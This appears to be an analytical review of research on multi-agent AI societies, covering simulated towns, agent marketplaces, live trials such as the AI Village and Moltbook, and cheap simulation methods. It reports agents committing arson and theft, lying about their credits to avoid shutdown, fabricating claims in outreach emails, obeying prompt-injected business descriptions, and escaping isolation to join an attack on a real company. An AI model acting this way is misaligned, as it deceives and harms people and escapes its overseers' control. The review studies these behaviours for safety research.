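The evidence is a single episode. The mixed town had two Claude agents, Lovely and Kade. Lovely broke no rules, and Kade broke none until the tenth day, while a Gemini agent called Flora was setting fire to building after building. After Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were the only violations in the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions. The study's definition of crime includes the thefts but not the threat, although the total of 237 seems to count the threat too.

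Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, 1,826 actions would produce about 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time. This calculation overstates the contrast because it treats the three violations as independent, when they were plainly part of one quarrel. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, which strengthens the contrast, but they weren't provoked by having their homes burned down.

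The study therefore shows that a Claude agent can steal when provoked in a way that never occurred in the all-Claude town. It doesn't show that the agent learned to steal by imitating its neighbours, because an agent with the same disposition in both towns could have behaved the same way. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by scripting an arsonist that burns other agents' homes but never Kade's. If Kade then began stealing from bystanders, imitation would be the more likely explanation. Claude agents were more honest in the mixed town than in the all-Claude town, and none of the mixed town's confirmed lies came from them.

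The Grok agents changed much more, committing violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think the more peaceful majority restrained them. But Grok agents also had different jobs in the two towns. In the Grok town, Flora and Anchor were central to the first day's fighting. Flora's job was to control the flow of credits, and Anchor's was to provoke productive conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary. In the mixed town, both ran on Gemini.

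Akkil and colleagues reply that the model matters more than the job. Kade, the risk researcher, committed violations in 3.6% of actions when run on Grok and 0.07% when run on Claude. But those figures come from different towns, so Kade's neighbours differed as well as the model. Within the mixed town, the violation rates of the three Gemini agents ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%. Repeating the mixed town with the models rotated through the jobs would help separate the effects of model and job.

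### Magentic Marketplace: agents that buy and sell

In a market, researchers can often calculate the best possible result and measure how far the agents fall short. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where every customer and every business has its own agent. One version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in some experiments and contractors in others, and their menus, services and prices are invented.

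Suppose a customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory and gets back restaurants' names and short descriptions. The agent then messages some of the restaurants to ask about prices and amenities. A restaurant's agent can answer in text or send a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. To accept, the customer's agent sends a payment that identifies the proposal, and the central software completes the sale.

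Each purchase is scored by the customer's utility:

U = V × F − P.

V is what the right order is worth to the customer, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If an order costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who pays $18 for it gains $22. If the restaurant lacks something the customer required, such as live music, F is 0 and the customer loses the $18.

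Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. It leaves out businesses' gains and losses, so a $5 discount raises welfare by $5 even though the restaurant loses $5. The all-or-nothing rule also doesn't fit a customer who would be happy to eat flautas without music.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models, with five runs per experiment. Newer models have since replaced all the proprietary ones, so the results describe the agents of 2025. With ordinary search, the proprietary models did better for customers than a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities. When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

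In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced consumer welfare by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its results did not improve.

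#### Manipulation

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rivals. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction the agent must obey. One of these businesses announced an emergency and told agents not to contact any other restaurant.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the emergency message sometimes worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two of the small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often directed all their payments to the dishonest business. The third open model, Qwen3-14b, paid dishonest businesses very little only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

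Dishonest businesses face no penalty in this market, because it has no reviews or refunds and agents don't learn from earlier purchases. A restaurant that invents an award can therefore mislead the next customer just as easily. The experiment reasonably tests how gullible an agent is on its first visit, but it can't show whether reputation would drive such restaurants out of the market.

#### Favouring early offers

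Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but it was sometimes smaller. With GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, for example, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of about 4.5. A business's position in the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices.

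A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but is worse off if a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit of taking the first offer helps explain why longer search results reduced welfare. Agents that contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to receive an unsuitable offer first.

The timing of offers contributes to this result, because they arrive one at a time and an agent can pay before seeing the rest. Speed would matter much less if the platform collected offers for a minute and showed them together. An experimenter who batched offers this way for convenience might never have discovered the bias. It would be a minor concern for someone studying a real platform that batches offers.

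Bansal and colleagues generated a few suitable businesses for each customer and ensured that no customer's order was contained in another's. Their 400-agent market is therefore closer to a hundred small contests between restaurants than to one crowd competing for the same tables, and it doesn't test what happens when a thousand assistants all want the same thing.

### General platforms

Experimenters can build a world with Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, instead of writing one from scratch. It uses a game master, an idea from tabletop role-playing games. Agents describe the actions they attempt in ordinary language, and the game master, usually another language model, determines what happens. This lets agents try things that nobody programmed. But if an assistant tries to talk a clerk into giving it an extra swimming place, its success depends on what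 the game master treats as plausible, so a different model in that role could produce a different society.

AgentSociety, which researchers at Tsinghua University released in 2025, simulates a city with more than 10,000 agents. The agents travel, work, spend money and talk to one another, and their simulated needs and emotions influence what they do. The simulated city and economy are much simpler than real ones, so findings about prices or commuting depend partly on how the researchers modeled them.

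OASIS, from 2024, can run up to a million agents because it simulates much less of life. Its agents use a copy of a social network such as X or Reddit, where they post, comment and follow one another. A recommendation system selects what each agent sees, and a clock wakes agents according to how active they are at different hours. The recommendation system effectively determines which agents meet, so changing it could change how a rumour spreads even if the agents stayed the same.

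AgentSociety and OASIS were designed mainly to simulate people. Someone who uses them to study deployed agents has to remove some of the human traits that make these platforms attractive. A booking assistant doesn't need food or sleep, and a simulated mood could change its decisions in ways that wouldn't occur in a real assistant.

### What realism buys, and what it costs

The main benefit of a realistic world is that agents can do things the experimenter didn't specify in advance. In Emergence World, agents had credits, private balances, messages and a reason to avoid being shut down, and some of them thought of pretending to be poor. In an abstract game, the experimenter would have had to think of that lie first and offer it as an option.

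Each realistic detail in a simulated town is another possible cause of what the agents do. The crimes in the Gemini town might be partly due to the influence score, the arson tool, the job descriptions, the shortage of credits or the long memories. Live news and weather add causes that the experimenter doesn't control, although Akkil and colleagues note that users of the platform can switch them off. Changing each of the nine parts of the world in turn, and running each changed version and the original ten times, would take 100 towns. The five towns in the study averaged about 14,000 logged actions each, so 100 towns would produce about 1.4 million. This design would still miss any effect that requires two changes at once, and testing every combination of changes would take 512 versions.

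It takes fewer resources to discover a behaviour in the realistic world and then look for the smallest world that still produces it. For the false pleas of poverty, the smallest world might be a handful of agents with private balances, a cost of staying alive and a way to ask each other for credits. An experimenter could run it hundreds of times, with and without scarcity. If the lies still appeared, they wouldn't depend on the town's constitution, jobs or weather. If they disappeared, the experimenter could restore the missing parts one at a time, starting with the nine days of shared history before the first lie in the Claude town.

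## Running or observing agents in live settings

Live settings involve real people, who can lose money, get annoyed, change their minds or stop taking part. By contrast, no real person lost money when a Claude agent in Emergence World lied about its credits. Agents in live settings also have a variety of owners, who give them instructions that no experimenter would think to write.

Live studies differ mainly in how much the researchers control. In a supervised trial, people agree to let agents act for them, and the organisers choose the agents' tools and limits. In a field project such as the AI Village, the organisers run the agents but let them deal with strangers on the open internet. Other researchers only collect data from a public platform that someone else runs, much as economists study markets where firms have adopted pricing software. Researchers with less control see more unplanned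 behaviour but have more difficulty identifying its cause.

### Agents that trade for colleagues

The most controlled of these trials is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers served as instructions for that employee's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employees.

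Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. They learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after answering a survey about all four.

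In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Anthropic could have measured the price gap in a closed world, but it needed real owners to find out that the people who got worse prices didn't notice.

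As with the upgraded booking assistants, we can't infer from the price gap what would happen if everyone upgraded, and two markets of each kind are too few to find out. The setting was also unusually friendly. The traders were colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive. Even so, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, a mistake he could have prevented if the agent had asked him first.

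### Personal agents in a Californian village

In June 2026, the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary community in Northern California, offered personal agents to people staying more than a day. The organisers' own account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, reports 239 agents. The agents could read the village calendar, sign their owners up for events and negotiate with other residents' agents.

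Residents gave their agents 505 requests, such as finding a cofounder or a buyer for a spare bottle of milk. Software from Index Network, a partner in the trial, identified 9,688 possible links between people. Agents then negotiated over which introductions were worth making. Residents received 572 suggested introductions, about 6% of the possible links, and accepted 147, roughly a quarter.

An accepted suggestion meant that two people started chatting. The summary of Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese press account of the trial, reports these chats as 147 in-person meetings, but the organisers give no count of meetings. They also don't know how many of the pairs would have found each other anyway, in a village full of people who had come to meet one another. For the next trial, they want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents whose decisions people confirm,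 and a mixture of the two.

The trial did show how slow people are compared with their agents. The median successful negotiation between agents took 4.9 seconds, while the median time from finding a link to getting both people's agreement was 20 hours, about 15,000 times as long. For matchmaking at least, this counts against Soto's hope that simulations of fast agents could simplify the outside world. A simulation in which the agents' owners answered instantly would leave out almost all of the waiting and anything that changed during it.

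Some problems appeared only in the village as a whole. Agents working for different owners used up a shared supply of credits for running the models. Residents also had more promising conversations available than they had time for. One resident found that arranging meetings had itself become a burden, so an agent may make things worse by finding its owner five more interesting people, even if that is its job.

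Residents also used their agents to create personas, called Sims, that divided $10,000 of community money among 35 proposals. The owners had helped to write their Sims' values but didn't confirm the final allocation. One owner said their Sim voted much as they would have, while another corrected a vote. Two comments are too few to show how well the 82 Sims represented their owners. The organisers could have measured this by asking each owner to vote before seeing the Sim's choice.

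### The AI Village: agents among strangers

The AI Village has run since April 2025, and its agents have no individual owners. Each agent has its own computer, an email account and full internet access, and they share a group chat. The organisers usually set a new goal every week or few weeks. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. In its first nine months, which Tekofsky reviews in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, 19 models from five companies worked on 16 goals. By June 2026, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, it had more than 15 agents working four hours each weekday and cost around $10,000 a month.

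The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park, with help from people who could post in the group chat at the time. After the organisers closed the chat to outsiders, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, which lacked a control condition.

False beliefs often spread through the group. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, hallucinated a list of 93 contacts, the others agreed that it existed, and they wasted more than eight hours on it. In another case, the agents built a website to help people check whether they qualified for benefits and offered it to charities, including Heifer International, which politely declined. Kozobarich reports that the agents recorded this reply as evidence that the site was useful, then exaggerated it until they were telling other organisations that Heifer used the site to check more than 100 million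 people.

During outreach for this website and for a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing made-up claims. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented many of the addresses. An experiment in a closed world could also have revealed that the agents made things up. But it might not have shown that some people would see the agents' sincere thank-you emails as spam, since a language model playing the recipient might well have replied with delight.

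Because of the false claims, the organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. This count excludes self-serving false claims that agents made without any sign of intent. Agents may also not treat a live setting as real. In late 2025, some of them reasoned as if they were in a test, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote of the date "in this simulation".

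Tekofsky describes the Village as an existence proof, which shows that a behaviour can happen but not how often or why. Each model usually has only one copy with a continuous memory, so a quirk could come from the model or from something that happened to that copy months earlier. Repeating a goal doesn't solve this problem. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that more capable agents raised only $510 in the second charity fundraiser, but fewer people were watching, outsiders could no longer post in the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also did most of their promotion on sites for other agents, and those agents are unlikely to have much money.

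### Moltbook: a public forum for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. The agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, as people do on Reddit.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 4.2 million posts from the platform's first eight months. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. The activity resembles that of human forums in several ways. A few posts attract most of the comments, a few communities attract most of the posts, and interest in a post fades at a similar rate. The researchers found these patterns after removing posts flooded by spam, which made up under 1% of all posts but held about half of the collected comments.

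These similarities are weak evidence about the agents themselves. De Marzo and colleagues note that the same statistical patterns appear in biological networks and financial markets. Moltbook also copies Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by votes. Such a feed would direct attention to popular posts whether its readers were humans or agents.

One clear difference from Reddit is that upvotes on Moltbook don't keep pace with comments. A discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. The researchers tested four explanations, including heavier downvoting of long discussions, and rejected them all.

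#### How deep the conversations go

The studies give very different figures for how often agents hold conversations. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that in 85.6% of discussions in the first 40 days, no reply ever received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues put the share at only 13.2%, but they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments, which have far more chances to branch. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some nested comments, so their figure could be too high.

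Both groups found that conversations were shallow. In the longer discussions that De Marzo and colleagues studied, the deepest chain typically had three levels, and larger discussions grew wider without getting much deeper. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, whereas Reddit users take part in roughly 30–40% of theirs. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

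#### Whether agents influence one another

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents interacted a great deal but had little influence on one another. The average topic of posts settled quickly, while individual posts stayed diverse. Agents barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no lasting leaders emerged. De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the platform's human-like patterns to agents following majorities and favouring popular content.

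Both could be right, because an agent can join a crowded discussion without changing what it writes about the next day. Li and colleagues also had data for only about the first three weeks, so they would have missed any influence that builds up slowly.

Agents can also behave alike because they follow the same instructions. By default, each agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to trace six changes to the platform's instructions. New limits on posting changed behaviour at once, but agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. The instructions might also help explain the odd voting pattern. If thousands of agents changed their habits in the same week because their instructions had been edited, an experimenter could easily conclude that a norm had spread among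 them.

### Why accounts are not independent agents

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 185,000 accounts posted or commented in the first eight months. According to De Marzo and colleagues, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more accounts with a simple script.

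The formula for agents that share a run can also roughly estimate how much information is lost when accounts share an owner. If the correlation between accounts with the same owner were 0.1, 1.5 million accounts would provide as much information as about 155,000 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that number would fall to about 34,000. Both figures are too high, because accounts with different owners still use the same software and fetch the same checklist. Moltbook is a single run for questions about the platform as a whole, such as whether it develops stable leaders.

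Activity counts can mislead in the same way. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus from the AI Village had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. Huxiu reports that two posts in one discussion on the forum at the Californian village, apparently from different agents, came from the same account. Researchers therefore need to report at least the number of owners, the number of active accounts and the share of activity from the busiest few accounts.

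### Separating agents' posts from people's

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. But owners can tell their agents what to post, and for a time a security flaw let people post as any agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. (This is a separate study from the one by Li, Li and Zhou.) An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. It is about 0.1 for gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours, and more than 1 for gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours.

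Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts over two weeks, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between.

These percentages are much less certain than they look, because an agent can post irregularly without human prompting. If an agent checks the site every 30 minutes and posts, at random, after one check in ten, its coefficient of variation over a long period would be √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, so Li's method would place it in the middle group. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post after more than three-quarters of its checks. Conversely, the method would classify a spammer's script that posts every hour as autonomous.

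Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new login details. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive owners had logged them back in. But Li also writes that scheduled agents resumed first because they didn't need manual help. These two descriptions of the restart can't both be right, which weakens the check considerably.

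Li traced six widely shared themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly. Another, agents' habit of writing about "my human", used a phrase from the platform's own instructions. Li also takes the themes' decline after the shutdown as evidence that people had been promoting them, but all six declined, and fashions normally fade on their own. The study gives good reason not to treat the famous posts as spontaneous, but it doesn't establish who wrote them.

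De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. That is probably true, but one instruction from a person can produce thousands of posts. Li found that four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on one day, and concluded that the accounts were a coordinated operation. Experimenters running their own trial can avoid most of this inference by recording whether each action followed a message from the owner, a scheduled check or a message from another agent.

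### What went wrong in 2026

More realistic experiments give agents more ways to do harm. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access in 122 runs. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%). The rate in another trial would depend on its models and tasks, but at 8%, a pilot of ten runs would have about a 42% chance of showing no unsanctioned actions. A pilot without any is therefore weak evidence that wider access is safe.

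In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a July cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

Nobody had designed this as a live experiment. Researchers who build closed worlds therefore need to test whether those worlds are actually closed, before the agents start and while they are running. Isolation matters for statistics as well as safety, because agents that exchange messages aren't independent observations.

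### Consent, access, monitoring and stopping

An owner can consent to a trial only for themselves. Suppose the operator of the swimming platform recruits 50 volunteers whose upgraded assistants compete with the public for places. The swimmers who lose places to them haven't agreed to take part. The operator could instead set aside some extra places and let only volunteers' assistants compete for them, so that only volunteers can lose out. This is a sensible place to start, although it makes the trial less realistic because the rest of the public can't react.

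Consent procedures also have to let researchers withhold information when the experiment depends on it. If Anthropic had told its employees which model they had, it couldn't have learned whether they would notice the difference. Concealing it seems acceptable when people have agreed to take part, can lose only small sums and learn the truth afterwards. It would be much harder to defend if the agents were negotiating people's salaries.

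Researchers can widen agents' access in stages. At first, agents can read real information and draft actions that nobody carries out. They can then act with a person's approval, and eventually on their own within a spending limit. The AI Village instead narrowed its agents' access after the fabricated emails. Its agents now have to submit a recipient and a message before contacting anyone new, and the staff approve only messages that would be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith lists exceptions for replies to people who wrote first and for contact with AI agents outside the Village. The second exception could become a problem, because many outside agents presumably work for people who never agreed to hear from the Village.

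When staff must approve agents' actions, the rejected requests can still show what the agents would have done. If agents ask to send 300 emails and the staff reject 280, the experimenters learn almost as much about the agents as they would have by letting them send everything. Rejecting the emails avoids bothering the 280 recipients, but the experimenters don't learn how those people would have reacted.

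Monitoring needs to compare agents' claims with records the agents can't edit, because an agent's reasoning may contain no sign that it is making something up. It also needs to cover the whole population. In the Californian village, checking each agent separately could have found nothing wrong while their combined use exhausted the shared credits. Useful totals include the number of messages each outsider receives, spending from shared accounts, and traffic between agents that shouldn't be in contact.

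Experimenters should set the stopping rules before they start, because exciting results could make them reluctant to stop later. The rules might pause every agent after the first unapproved contact with an outsider, or pause the trial when complaints or spending pass a set level. Someone must also have the authority and the technical means to stop all the agents at once, and a plan for handling any payments or promises the agents leave unfinished.

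A pause can also change the population. By Li's measure, 9.2% of active Moltbook accounts looked autonomous just before the February shutdown and 47.9% just after it. Even if that measure is crude, the accounts active after the restart were plainly not a random sample of those active before it. Experimenters who pause a trial should therefore save each agent's memory and settings, record which agents return, and analyse the two periods separately.

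## Making large populations affordable with stand-ins

Experimenters can simulate a population by calling a language model for every decision, but the bill grows with the number of agents and the length of the run. Suppose 1,000 booking assistants each make 200 decisions, and for each decision the model reads 3,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of instructions and memory and writes 300. Suppose the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These prices are illustrative, so an experimenter should substitute current ones.

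One run then contains 200,000 decisions. Its 600 million input tokens cost $1,200 and its 60 million output tokens cost $600, so the run costs $1,800, or 0.9 cents per decision. An experiment with two conditions and 30 runs per condition costs $108,000. With 100,000 assistants it would cost $10.8 million, and more if the assistants' memories grew during the run.

Better engineering can save a lot of time. *OpenCity* (2024), a platform for simulating city life, keeps sending requests while it waits for earlier answers and condenses the prompts. Its simulation time per agent fell from 36.25 seconds with one agent to 0.06 seconds with 10,000, so the larger simulation took about ten minutes. But sending requests without waiting doesn't reduce the number of tokens the experimenter pays for.

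A stand-in makes a simulation cheaper by replacing calls to the language model with a simpler model of the agent's behaviour. This can be a table of probabilities, an answer shared by similar agents, a program or a fitted formula. Each leaves out something about the agent, which limits the questions it can be used to study.

### Reading a table of probabilities from the model

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents playing the naming game. Two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters.

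This agent can be in only 1,365 situations. Each encounter has four possible records, because the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. Five encounters therefore give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories, and agents that have had fewer than five encounters add another 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 341.

For each of these memories, the researchers gave the model a prompt describing it. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token it could write next. The researchers read the scores at the point where the chosen word would appear, kept those of the two permitted words, A and B, and converted them into probabilities:

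P(A) = e^(w_A/T) / (e^(w_A/T) + e^(w_B/T)).

Here w_A and w_B are the scores, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A 88% of the time at the researchers' temperature of 0.5, and 73% of the time at 1.

After that, the simulation needs no language model. The software looks up each agent's memory in the table, draws a word with the listed probability, and updates both agents' memories. At 0.9 cents each, the 1,365 calls would cost about $12, however many agents the experimenter simulates. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused these tables to study how the pattern of connections affects conventions among up to 100,000 agents. At that size, one round contains 200,000 decisions, as many as a whole run of the booking example,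 and a run could last up to 100,000 rounds.

They could reuse the tables because the original prompts didn't mention a wider population or how partners met. A real agent might behave differently if it knew its partner had a thousand contacts, and the tables can't capture that difference.

To check the method, Flint and colleagues had Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, write out 1,000 answers for each of the 64 possible memories of three encounters. The answers differed significantly from the table for 4 of the 64, and chance alone would produce about 3. They also ran whole populations with direct calls to the model, for two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama 3.1. The share of runs that settled on each word closely matched the simulations. This second check is less precise because each population size had only 50 direct runs, or 20 with Llama. With 50 runs, chance can move the share by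 about 14 percentage points either way.

The main limitation is that tables grow quickly as agents remember more encounters. Remembering ten encounters instead of five requires about 1.4 million entries, which would cost about $12,600 to fill, and remembering twenty requires about 1.5 trillion. If an agent reads free text, no finite table can list every situation it might face.

The method also requires the choice to depend only on the prompt, so Flint and colleagues had the models answer first and give reasons afterwards. If an agent reasons before it chooses, its reasoning can differ each time, so the experimenter has to estimate each probability from repeated calls. The same is true if the provider doesn't reveal the model's scores. With 100 calls for each of the 1,365 memories, the table would cost about $1,200, and its entries would have standard errors of up to 5 percentage points.

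### Sharing answers among similar agents

When agents differ in only a few relevant ways, an experimenter can sort them into types and call the model once or a few times per type. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) call these types archetypes in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, where they simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the model a person's age, gender, income and location, along with recent case numbers and any stimulus payment, and asked it whether that person would stay at home and whether they would work.

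The software assigns each simulated person to a type and calls the model several times per type to estimate the probability of a "yes". It then makes a separate random draw from that probability for each person, so people of the same type don't all do the same thing. In a post announcing the work, *New Paper at AAMAS 2025*, Chopra (2025) puts the cost of recreating census-level information this way at "a few hundred dollars".

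The saving depends on the number of agents per type. Suppose the booking assistants come in 40 types, and the experimenter makes 20 calls per type at each of the 200 steps. Those 160,000 calls cost $1,440, which is only slightly less than the $1,800 it would cost to call the model directly for each of 1,000 assistants. With 100,000 assistants, the same 160,000 calls would still cost $1,440, while direct calls would cost $180,000.

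Archetypes discard lasting differences between agents of the same type. Suppose half the assistants of one type always honour their reservations and the other half never do. The simulation would give every assistant of that type an independent 50% chance of honouring its reservation each day. The average is correct, but nobody can learn which assistants to trust, so a reputation system that would work well in the real population would look useless. The experimenter could include past conduct in the definition of each type, but the number of types would then multiply as the entries in a response table do.

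Chopra and colleagues report that archetypes performed better than simple behavioural rules and better than agents that each called the model individually. The populations of individual agents were smaller because of their cost, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing answers. It also used data on people, so it doesn't show that archetypes can stand in for deployed agents.

### Having the model write its strategy once

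Another approach is to ask the model for a complete strategy in advance and run that strategy as an ordinary program, as Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had in mind assistants that share an online service and act too often for their owners to approve each action, so owners can only give general directions.

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all with low reasoning effort to save money. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a game in ordinary language, then to turn its description into Python code. The prompt for the description asked for either a "collective" attitude, which puts the group first, or a "selfish" one, with four synonyms for each so that the results wouldn't depend on one word. The researchers regenerated code that crashed but kept code that ran,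 even if it played badly. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the round before.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The software doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes one unit, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Contributions beyond that number are wasted.
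- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest. If everyone takes the smaller of two amounts, the stock grows back fully each round. If everyone takes the larger, nothing is left after one round.

#### Welfare in mixed groups

The researchers formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one model's strategies, varied the share of collective strategies, and ran 200 games with each mixture. At the largest size, each mixture involved more than a million decisions. They measured welfare on a scale from 0%, the worst total the group could get, to 100%, the best.

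In the public goods game, Gemini did well even in groups made up entirely of selfish strategies, because until the final round those strategies cooperated more than the other models' selfish ones. With Claude and GPT, welfare collapsed when the share of collective strategies was around 40%. GPT groups with a selfish majority got nearly the worst possible result.

Welfare in the collective risk game was highest when about half the strategies were collective, since contributions beyond that are wasted. Claude needed a collective share of about 40% to reach high welfare, compared with 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini. When most strategies were selfish, larger groups did worse than smaller ones with all three models.

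Gemini's results in the common pool game depended heavily on group size. In groups of four, it did well with every mixture of attitudes. In groups of 64, even an entirely collective group reached only 50% of the scale, while entirely collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have picked Gemini as the safest model for this game. The paper doesn't establish why Gemini failed, but Gemini's strategies are programs, so someone could read them and find out, which would be much harder with a table of probabilities.

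#### Imitation among 512 users

In another experiment, 512 simulated users each had a model and an attitude. In each generation they played in groups of 4 or 64 until everyone had played four games. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(their payoff − own payoff))),

with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one whose payoff is 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time. The pressure to imitate success is therefore mild, but it adds up over 2,000 generations. Occasional random changes kept every option available. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

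| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, users drifted towards selfish strategies in all three games. By the end, 80% of users in the collective risk game and 65% in the public goods game had a selfish GPT assistant. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23%, no better than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some happened to contain only cooperators, whose high payoffs attracted imitators.

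The public goods game also makes selfishness more tempting in larger groups. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. The result therefore doesn't show that group size alone makes agents more selfish.

The drift persisted when the imitation process changed. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference. In groups of 64, weaker imitation left more collective users (between 23% and 36%), but welfare was still at most 26%.

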